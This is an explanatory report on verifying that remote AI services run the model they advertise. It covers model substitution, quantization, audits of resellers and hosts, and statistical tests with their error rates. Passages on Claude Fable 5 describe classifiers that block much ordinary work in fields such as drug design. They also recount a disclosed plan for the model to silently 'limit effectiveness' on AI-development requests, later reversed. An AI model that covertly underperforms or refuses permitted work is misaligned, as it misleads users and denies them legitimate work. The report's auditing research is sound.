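# Can users verify that a remote AI service ran the model it claims?

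## What a user of a remote model can see, and what "the claimed model" means

A large language model is a program that continues a text. The strongest ones need far more memory and computing power than a laptop has, so most people use a model that a company runs in a data center and sells access to over the internet. The user's software sends a prompt and the name of a model, and the company returns text and bills for it. Verifying remote inference (inference is running a trained model on a prompt) means establishing, with better evidence than the company's word, that the named model wrote that text. Audits of commercial services have found a fair number whose answers did not match the named model. Verification involves several questions, because a model's name covers more than one thing that a user might care about.

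### From prompt to answer

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models to name a random number between 1 and 100. To make such a request, the user's software sends the prompt to an endpoint, a network address at which one company offers one named model. The software also sends a few settings and the model's name, which is only a string of characters such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

The provider is the party that runs the model and sends back the answer. It usually puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's. The system prompt may set the tone, rule out subjects or describe tools, and users rarely see it. Software then splits all the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A common word is often one token, while a rare word such as "unverifiable" may take three or four.

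The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 2-70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. The provider's computers combine the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "42" a probability of 0.5, "37" 0.3 and "73" 0.2. Lowering T to 0.5 increases the contrast between them and raises the probability of "42" to about 0.66. As T approaches 0, the probability of "42" approaches 1.

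The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end.

Because of sampling, a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. Many models will sometimes reply "37", and an honest provider that gets the same prompt twice may reply "42" and then "73". Even at T = 0, two honest runs can give different answers because different chips and programs round numbers differently. The full probability distribution over answers characterizes a model, but the user sees only individual samples from it.

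The user gets back the text, a token count for billing, and usually the model's name again. The provider's software adds that name, and no step of the model's calculation produces it, so a provider that ran a different model could return the same name.

Asking the model what it is works no better. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models, which gave a family name and a developer but nothing reliable about size or precision. A one-line system prompt asserting another identity was generally enough to change the reply. Some services send more than text. Of the eleven whose interfaces Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025, seven returned probabilities for at least the chosen token, and OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidates. The other four, including Anthropic, returned none. OpenAI has also attached a field to replies,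 `system_fingerprint`, which its documentation describes as identifying the configuration behind a reply. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that OpenAI has never published the field's precise meaning, now marks it as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface. All of this extra information, like the model's name, comes from the provider.

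### Who handles the request

A model's developer trains it and may also run it. If the weights are public, other companies can host the same model and compete on price. Routers pass each request to one of these hosts. There are also resellers, and the app the user opens may buy access from one of them. A request can therefore pass through several companies, each of which knows the next only through a contract.

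Routers depend on what their hosts tell them. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) describes how the router OpenRouter dropped three hosts in November 2026, after outside researchers reported signs that certain hosts were violating their own data policies. The incident involved customers' data, not swapped models, but OpenRouter needed outsiders to discover the problem even though it had a commercial relationship with every host it listed.

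The least transparent link is the reseller that *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a "shadow API". Such a service uses its own account to sell access to a developer's closed model, does not document where it sends requests, and gets around the developer's regional restrictions. People use these services because official prices can be too high for students, foreign cards may not work, and OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. They cannot check whether they get the model they pay for.

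Anyone who does try to check is the verifier: the user, an auditor acting for many users, or a regulator.

### What the name stands for

In ordinary software, a name and version number identify one file, and anyone can confirm that two copies are identical. Hosted models lack this property. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the name as referring to a configuration that includes the weights, system prompts, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware, all of which the provider can change while keeping the name. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually flattering. OpenAI traced this to a training update and rolled it back within four days. The model was labeled "GPT-4o" throughout, and in OpenAI's view it had not been substituted.

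Even a published model's name can be ambiguous. According to *Sable* (2026), the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Anthropic used in a recent cryptographic experiment was a third party's 4-bit release of the 400.7-billion-weight model. Whether a host that runs this release is running "Llama 4 Maverick" depends on what the host promised. So a user who wants to check "the model" has to specify which claim they are checking.

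The first is that these weights, and no others, produced the answer. Providers typically breach this by substituting a cheaper model, such as a smaller one from the same family, an older release, or one from another family. They usually do it to save money, because a small model occupies fewer chips, but a provider under heavy load may also reroute requests to keep the service up. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposed test for substitution, focuses mainly on a provider that sends only a small share of requests to the substitute, which saves money and leaves most answers genuine.

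A host can also reduce a model's precision through quantization, which means storing or computing the weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. The weights of Llama 2-70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and would take up 35 GB at 4 bits, so the host needs less hardware for each customer. The quantized model is recognizably the same, but some of its answers change. A host that runs 4-bit weights breaks its promise if it advertised 16-bit weights, but not if it advertised 4-bit ones.

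A user may also want to know that the model read the right text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists a cheaper system prompt and a shortened context among the ways providers can save money. The context is everything the model takes into account, including earlier turns of the conversation, and every token in it takes computing time. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent truncation" for cases where an intermediary sets a limit lower than the model's own and drops part of the history, or cuts off the end of the answer, without telling the user, so that the model seems forgetful.

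The amount of reasoning is harder to determine. Many models now write out long reasoning before the visible answer, and developers often hide this text but charge for it. Cutting the reasoning allowance saves computation in proportion. When the reasoning is hidden, the user sees at most a token count, which can be puzzling even when nothing is wrong. Bruckner found flagship chat endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word reply and showed no reasoning. A model may also produce only brief reasoning on its own, under exactly the configuration the provider promised, a complication that Song explicitly sets aside.

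"The claimed model" can also mean that every token of the answer came from this run of this model. A provider can instead return a stored answer to an earlier, similar request. It can also skip the checking step in speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them. The user then gets the small model's text. Other breaches are not about saving computation. A host that charges by the token could make more money by lengthening answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker alters the stream of tokens on its way to the user. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that a provider invents the results of tools, such as a search, that it runs on the model's behalf. In an agent, a program in which the model acts step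 by step on what the tools return, one false result can affect every later step.

The last claim is about how the developer trained the model, including the data, the amount of computation and the method. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training, and a developer that used data it would rather not disclose, or that needs to stay under a legal limit, has reason to misreport it. Evidence about a single answer can't verify this claim, because an endpoint can run exactly the promised weights even if the developer's account of their training is false.

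### Open and closed weights

All these claims are easier to test if the weights are open, meaning published by the developer. The verifier can then run the model, or pay someone trustworthy to run it, and compare the results. The main obstacle is expense. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) starts from the example of Llama 2-70B, which takes up 140 GB, too much for nearly any personal computer. Llama 4 Maverick is much larger. An auditor can pay this cost once on behalf of thousands of users.

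If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, a verifier who trusts the developer can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. A user has no such reference for checking the developer's endpoint itself. There, the user can at most ask for consistency, meaning that the model answering today is the one the developer described or the one an auditor examined earlier.

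If a model's weights are secret, the evidence that it ran must also not reveal them. *Sable* describes a system for proving that a particular model produced an answer, but each proof reveals a little of the calculation. This is harmless for a model with open weights. For a closed model, *Sable* estimates that a verifier could reconstruct the weights after about 20,000 proofs, which a busy service would quickly exceed.

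A commitment is a short published value that fixes a set of weights without revealing them, so a verifier can refer to weights it isn't allowed to see. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurer whose model for deciding claims has passed an audit. A customer wants to know that the insurer still uses the audited model, but the insurer wants to keep the model private. The insurer therefore publishes com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the model and ρ is a random number it keeps secret. The scheme must be binding, so the insurer cannot later produce a different model that fits the same value, and hiding, so the value reveals nothing about m.

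For open weights, a plain hash is enough, because anyone can download the weights and recompute it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about training, explains why the random ρ matters for closed weights. Quantized weights take few values. Four 4-bit weights have only 65,536 possible combinations, so without ρ mixed in, an outsider who knew their hash could try every combination and find the match.

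A commitment can cover more than weights. Song's also fixes the number formats, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule, so one published string specifies most of what the model's name leaves vague. An insurer that publishes a commitment could still run something else, so the verifier also needs evidence that a particular answer came from the committed setup.

Kinds of evidence differ in what the verifier needs to have and how much the provider needs to do. Recomputing an answer is powerful, but Song notes that it requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used in sampling, none of which a customer of a closed model has. *TOPLOC* requires less work, but the provider must still record small fingerprints of its internal calculations for another party to check. With secure hardware, as Miller (2026) describes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, the chip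 signs a certificate of the code it is running, and the verifier compares this with the fingerprints published for the source code.

| Kind of evidence | What the verifier must hold | Must the provider cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the answers | Many answers from the endpoint, and a trusted copy of the model, or a trusted endpoint, to compare them with | No, though some tests need token probabilities, which the provider can withhold |
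| Recomputation | The weights, the full prompt and the settings; for exact comparison, the random seed | Usually: it must share the seed or send fingerprints |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a file that shows a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs) | The commitment, the request, the answer and the proof | Yes, it must compute the proof |
| Attestation (a chip's signed statement of the software it has loaded) | The chip maker's public key and the expected fingerprints of the software | Yes, it must run the model on such hardware |
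| Records of training | A log of intermediate weights and data with the computing power to repeat part of the run, or a commitment and a proof | Yes, the developer must keep the records from the start |

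## Audits of live services

An auditor can test a live endpoint without the provider's help by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. The same model can answer a prompt differently each time, so the auditor needs a rule for telling a real difference from chance.

### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test, adopted by several later auditors, that compares two sets of answers. The standard version uses 25 prompts, each a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia with an instruction to continue the paragraph. The auditor collects 250 answers from the endpoint, about ten per prompt, and another 250 from a reference. For an open model, the reference is the published weights running on the auditor's own machine. Both run at temperature 1 and stop after 50 tokens.

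The auditor then needs a measure of how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. Counting whole words, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" agree in four positions out of five. Averaging this count over many pairs gives three numbers: R for two reference answers, E for two endpoint answers, and M for a mixed pair with one answer from each. The distance between the two sets is

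distance = R + E − 2M.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is close to zero. If instead two reference answers agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers in 20, and a mixed pair in 14, the distance is 12 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 4.

To find out whether a distance of 4 is large, the auditor draws both sets from the reference a thousand times, so that any distance between them is due to chance. If fewer than 1 percent of these distances reach 4, the test flags the endpoint. An endpoint running the claimed model therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of failing. An auditor who can't collect that many reference answers can mix the two real sets, split them at random many times, and see how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one.

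Before using the test on real services, Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them or adding a hidden statistical mark to their text. The test's median detection rate was 77.4 percent, but it was much weaker at distinguishing a model at 16 bits per weight from the same model at 32. In the audit, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions.

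In "Model Equality Testing," Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. They flagged 11 whose outputs differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.) For the two smallest models, they also used coding problems and general instructions as prompts, which exposed more differences than the Wikipedia snippets did. Checking one endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

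A flag shows that the answers differ but doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's are. Gao and colleagues read the sample answers as a sign of less varied output, though the distance alone might suggest a different model. Asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, the reference gave varied publication details, while all three printed Perplexity answers had "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". A host that ran the right weights at a lower temperature would produce the same pattern.

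### Resellers of closed models

In a March 2026 study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues used the developers' own endpoints as the reference for GPT-5 and Gemini because those models have closed weights.

Zhang and colleagues found the resellers through research code. Among 2,113 papers with public code at two 2024 conferences, they identified 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of them through an unofficial address. Searching GitHub for those addresses led to more projects and addresses, for a total of 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them. They then chose three services, which they call A, E and H, because these were popular, open to the public and offered all the model families in the study. They tested eight models on each service, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025.

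LLMmap identifies a hidden model by sending it a fixed set of questions, converting the answers into a list of numbers and finding the known model whose stored list is nearest. On the developers' own endpoints, LLMmap identified the right model in all eight cases. On the resellers' endpoints, it identified a model other than the one claimed in 11 of 24 cases (45.83 percent). In three more cases it identified the claimed model, but the match was markedly worse than on the official endpoint.

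LLMmap's errors are unlikely to account for all 11. Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints whose models they knew, and LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the claimed model 3 percent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 such endpoints.

Four of the 11 mismatches are less suspicious, though, because they point to a larger or newer model than the one on sale. For instance, service H's "GPT-5-mini" looked like GPT-5, and two services' "Gemini 2.0 Flash" looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller trying to cut costs has little reason to make such a swap, so confusion between closely related models, or a route that no longer offers the older one, seems at least as likely as deliberate substitution.

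Four other mismatches point to a small open model from a different developer. In two of them, LLMmap identified the supposed GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E as GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. Yet both endpoints scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly do that on its own. The services may have sent it only some requests, or LLMmap may have been wrong.

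The case of GPT-4o-mini at service H is more convincing. H charged 1.09 times OpenAI's price for it, and the answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that anyone can run cheaply. Zhang and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves on two benchmarks, to see how easily a customer would notice the swap:

| Benchmark | Official GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 44.61% | 42.93% |
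| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, exact numerical answers) | 14.44% | 3.33% |

A customer who checked the service with GPQA would see almost no difference. The gap on AIME is clear but rests on few problems. With 30 problems and three runs, the scores correspond to 13 and 3 correct answers out of 90. The endpoint at H did much worse than the official one on AIME, as the Qwen explanation predicts, and it also failed Gao and colleagues' test on both benchmarks.

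Across all the endpoints, that test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. It doesn't depend on a stored library of models, so it supports the conclusion that many of these endpoints differed from the official ones, even if LLMmap's matches are unreliable.

An endpoint can also match the right model and still give much worse answers. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, was 83.82 percent on Google's endpoint and about 37 percent on the resellers'. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced, which would save money and leave its style recognizable.

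The researchers use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the model advertised and the model the fingerprint indicates, and say that it does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller that buys from another reseller may not know about a swap further up the chain. They apply the 45.83 percent figure only to the 24 endpoints they tested, not to the other 14 services. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

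### Gateways and hosts in 2026

A later audit by Lin and colleagues, which appeared in April 2026, covered ten larger commercial intermediaries. They trained a classifier on answers from the official endpoints of 24 models and then asked each intermediary 55 questions five times per model. The classifier recognized GPT-5 in 97 percent of answers from OpenAI itself. Among the nine intermediaries that offered GPT-5, the rate was 89 percent or more for five, 71 percent for one, and 48, 35 and 13 percent for the other three. The low rates suggest substitution, but Lin and colleagues present them as a snapshot of one period. An intermediary that adds its own instructions to a request could also make the right model harder to recognize.

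In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 third-party services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official endpoint answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official endpoint's share in the same period. Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price had at least one model whose results differed from the official endpoint's by more than chance would explain, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The largest gap was at a cheap service whose "Claude Opus 5" answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, against 100 percent for Anthropic's endpoint.

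The evidence for a link with price is weaker than it looks. If price made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 7 percent of the time. The auditors had also added cheap services to their sample after a pilot. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of service and model. Nine pairs failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. One of those two was GPT-6 Astra at a service that charged the official price. It matched the reference in the first round but was 25 percentage points behind in the second. Asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. Wu and colleagues say this is consistent with part of the traffic going to a model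 with older knowledge, but they couldn't identify that model.

The auditors are equally cautious about the failures that persisted. One of the services charging the official price failed in both rounds for Claude Opus 5, and it reported about 59,500 more input tokens than Anthropic did for identical requests. Its answers mentioned disabled tools, as if the service had added a coding assistant's instructions to each question. Such instructions could lower the genuine model's score. In the auditors' own pilot, Opus went from 6 correct answers out of 40 to 20 when they removed one instruction about refusals from their prompt.

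Three services reported about 4,400 input tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36, a problem that has little to do with the model's identity. The auditors could check the account balance at one of these services, and it showed that customers pay for the extra tokens. Either a long hidden system prompt or a false count would explain the surplus.

Several hosts often serve the same open model, so users can compare the hosts' answers with each other. In July 2026, Bruckner did this for hosts on OpenRouter, using the random-number question and similar one-word prompts. Of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to run the same model, ten gave answers that differed by an amount typical of two different models. GPT-4, a closed model, also gave noticeably different answers on Microsoft's Azure than on OpenAI's own endpoint.

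Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. This doesn't show substitution, because if Writer built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, customers who ask for Palmyra X5 still get the model Writer sells under that name. The open question is how Writer describes the model's origin.

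In the same month, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also compared hosts that claimed to run the same model. Their test, IRIS, flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that does the arithmetic. A test this sensitive flags nearly every pair, so a flag is little help in judging whether the difference matters to a customer.

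### Audits by a developer

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, checks other companies' hosting of them against its own endpoint. It focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other programs, because one badly formed call can make an agent fail. In results dated November 15, 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counted 1,958 tool calls from that endpoint on a fixed set of prompts, 1,984 from Moonshot's faster version and 1,703 from the host Fireworks. All of them were correctly formed, so a check of the format alone would miss that Fireworks's version of the model made fewer calls.

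Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. But its verifier is open source, and hosts can rerun it.

A host can fail the verifier's test without cheating. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post by the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for serving models, describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's endpoint, which had produced no malformed calls in the test. The engineer used the published Kimi K2 weights with vLLM's default setup, and the first results were "broken" because of faults in the serving software. Moonshot has since worked with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix such faults. It now gives hosts early access to new models for testing and plans to maintain a public ranking of their results, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

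### Why there is no market-wide rate

It is tempting to combine these audits into an estimate of how often providers swap models, but they measure different things.

| Audit | What the auditors tested | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for open Llama models | Published weights | 11 differed |
| Zhang and colleagues, September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at 3 unofficial resellers | Developers' endpoints | 11 matched a different model |
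| Lin and colleagues, published April 2026 | 9 intermediaries offering GPT-5 | OpenAI's endpoint | At 3, the classifier recognized GPT-5 in fewer than half the answers |
| Bruckner, July 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts on one router | The other host in the pair | 10 pairs differed strongly |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin, published July 2026 | 15 pairs of hosts | The other host in the pair | 14 pairs differed |
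| Wu and colleagues, published November 2026 | 20 intermediaries | Developers' endpoints | 9 differed for at least one model |

None of the auditors drew a random sample of the market. Zhang and colleagues started from research code, which favors services popular with academics in countries where OpenAI does not sell. Wu and colleagues excluded services that had no English interface, accepted only cryptocurrency, or required a large deposit. The audits that compare hosts in pairs can show that two hosts differ, but not which one departed from the developer's version. None of the results is weighted by traffic, so a small service counts as much as a large one.

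A low rate in such a table would not show that the remaining endpoints ran the claimed models. Wu and colleagues found in simulations that a closely related cheaper model could often pass their test, especially when it answered only some of the requests.

### Announced rerouting

Some providers tell the customer when they send a request to a different model. Wu and colleagues treat such a fallback as normal service if the user has accepted it.

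When users send requests to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model may answer some of them. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of dangerous uses, such as in biology or cybersecurity. If a classifier blocks a request, the other model can answer it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later switched to Opus 5 for biology. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains how software can detect a block, pass the request to Opus 4.8 and account for the cost. The classifiers are deliberately broad. Anthropic says on its help page that they block a large share of ordinary work in fields such as drug design, and it advises professional biologists against using Fable models for now. Its Opus 5 and 5.5 models have similar checks, and Anthropic warns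 that text the user never typed, such as a web page or file that the model read, can cause a fallback.

An auditor who ignores these notices could mistake a fallback for fraud. For example, if a user sends a biology question to Fable 5 through an honest reseller, Opus 5 may answer it, and a fingerprint test would correctly show that the answer didn't come from Fable 5.

A provider can also disclose a restriction in general without telling customers when it applies, as Anthropic did with requests about developing advanced language models. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic wrote in the system card, a long technical document published with the model, that Claude would identify such requests and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported on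 June 11 that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and customers using the API would be given a reason.

Other companies disclose changes in their product names or settings. According to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, the coding company Cursor announced a router that picks a model for each request according to its complexity, and early users reportedly saved 30 to 50 percent. The report also says that OpenRouter allows requests to go to quantized versions unless the customer turns that option off. *Token Arena* (2026), a continuous benchmark of endpoints, looks for disclosure in the model name and on the price page. It does not penalize a host for serving a different version labeled "FP8", meaning 8-bit, but it does penalize a host that serves one under the original name without notice.

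Disclosure matters most at the developer's own endpoint because auditors of resellers use it as the reference, so an undisclosed change there changes the reference too. Even without a known change, the official GPT-6 Astra endpoint's accuracy on Wu and colleagues' questions varied between 95 and 99 percent, depending on when they asked. Outsiders had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare with the served version, and they learned of the hidden limit from Anthropic's system card.

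## How reliable tests on the answers are

Outsiders auditing a live service don't know which model ran, so they can't measure how often their test is wrong. Researchers therefore also test endpoints they set up themselves, or mix replies from models they know, and count the errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of endpoints running the claimed model that the test flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of real substitutions that it flags. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

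### What a 5 percent false-alarm rate means

If an auditor tests 100 honest endpoints with a test that has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, five will fail on average. The chance that none fails is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, so the auditor is almost certain to accuse someone wrongly. If the auditor also tests ten endpoints that run a different model from the one they claim, and the test detects 70 percent of them, the auditor will flag twelve endpoints on average. Five of those will be honest, and the auditor can't tell which.

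The auditor can retest the twelve flagged endpoints. If the false alarms were due to chance, few honest endpoints will fail twice. But an honest host that consistently differs from the reference, for example because it adds an instruction or uses different serving software, will keep failing. The auditor can instead require stronger evidence before flagging an endpoint. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent per endpoint, the chance of any wrong accusation among the 100 falls to about 5 percent, but the test misses more of the subtle substitutions.

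### Quantized copies

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tried the main kinds of test on model substitutions they had made themselves. A quantized copy of the claimed model was the hardest to detect.

One study trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training examples per version. In earlier work, the same setup had been about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80 percent accurate at telling larger and smaller models of one series apart. On the 8-bit copies, all 32 combinations of model version and classifier scored between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, about the same as guessing.

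Benchmark scores were little better at detecting a substituted model. Llama-3-70B answered 78.2 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy answered 77.8 percent. The copy scored higher than the original on GPQA. Cai and colleagues point out that accuracy falls at high temperatures, so a provider that does not disclose its temperature can blame a poor score on that setting.

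The two-sample test detected 8-bit copies of three small models less than 20 percent of the time, even when every reply came from the copy. It did better on two 70-billion-weight models. But when only 20 percent of the replies came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware. An auditor who has the weights can compute each token's probability and compare it with the provider's reported value. The comparison cannot be exact because the probabilities shifted slightly with the chip and the software version. A provider can also stop reporting them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably audit every kind of service if the provider was determined to evade detection, and they recommended secure hardware.

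### Tests that use the published weights

If the model's weights are open, the auditor can use them to score the provider's text, even when the provider returns no probabilities. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once, and generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model.

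Every reply then gets a score. At each position, the claimed model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A reply made only of top-ranked tokens scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Each endpoint reply is placed among the 100 local ones by score. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, every place from first to last is equally likely, so over 100 prompts the places spread evenly. If it runs something else, the places cluster, and a standard test measures how far they are from an even spread.

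For each substitute, Zhu and colleagues report the detection rate averaged over every share of substituted replies from 0 to 100 percent. On this measure, a perfect test scores slightly below 1, and a test that does no better than its 5 percent false-alarm rate scores 0.05. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the scores were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, all higher than the two-sample test's scores with the same number of requests. For 8-bit copies they were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, so the test detected almost none of these substitutions. It was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

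The same experiments show that a trivial difference can cause a false alarm. The two-sample test flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the two-sample test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials.

*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, also uses the weights but looks for single replies that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The signal is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives a token. Take again a model that answers "42" with probability 0.5, "37" with 0.3 and "73" with 0.2. The surprisal of "73" is 1.61, and the model's average surprisal at this point is 1.03, so "73" is 0.58 above average. "42" is 0.34 below it. When the claimed model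 wrote the whole reply, such differences roughly cancel over many tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, however, would be about 8 above the same average, and a few of those are hard to cancel. The score of a reply is

z = Σ(s − h) / √Σv,

where s is the surprisal of each token, h is the average surprisal the model expects at that position, and v is the variance around that average.

Hosts also choose different temperatures, which makes all their replies a little more or less surprising. *API-TAIL* therefore first looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. This distinguishes a different temperature, which shifts every reply's score slightly, from a substitute model that answers one request in ten, which produces a few extreme scores.

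To set the threshold, the researchers generated replies with the real weights under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use. They then limited how many replies could score above 3, so that honest audits would exceed the limit at most 5 percent of the time under any configuration. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, an honest endpoint would score above 3 only about once in 740 replies, so most of that allowance is for legitimate settings such as penalties on repeated words. When the researchers left penalties out of the configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of audits.

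The researchers measured false alarms on 26 real endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. All 26 advertised at least 8-bit weights or stated no precision, obeyed the temperature setting and documented no system prompt of their own. No endpoint failed the test more than 6.9 percent of the time, within the 10 percent limit set in advance. To measure detection, the researchers mixed real replies from substitutes with replies they generated from the claimed model. With 200 requests and substitutes supplying 10 percent of the replies, the detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings. After the researchers adapted the rank test and the two-sample test to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither detected any of the 10 percent substitutions it was tried on.

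The remaining settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With short replies, the test detected it 33 or 42 percent of the time, depending on the host, and 62 or 71 percent of the time with 400 requests. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the old release, even when it produced a quarter of the replies.

*API-TAIL* counts 4-bit weights among its honest configurations, so it is also not a test for quantization and would be of little use for catching a host that promised 16-bit weights and served 4-bit ones. Three Qwen hosts that ran 4-bit weights passed almost every audit. The five 4-bit Gemma hosts passed on short replies but failed between 2 and 53 percent of the time on long ones. Some of the Gemma hosts also ignored the temperature setting, so it isn't clear what caused the failures.

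### Tests that need only a trusted endpoint

Bruckner's single-token fingerprints, which also work for closed models, use about the least text possible. The test asks ten questions, each in four languages, including requests for a random number, a favorite color, a random city and a coin flip. The fingerprint is the set of 40 answer distributions, which differ a lot between models. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

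To measure the errors, Bruckner split each model's answers in half. A comparison of two halves from the same model should pass, and a comparison of halves from different models should fail. The result is an equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. It fell as the number of queries rose:

| Question-and-language pairs | Queries to the endpoint | Equal error rate |
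|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

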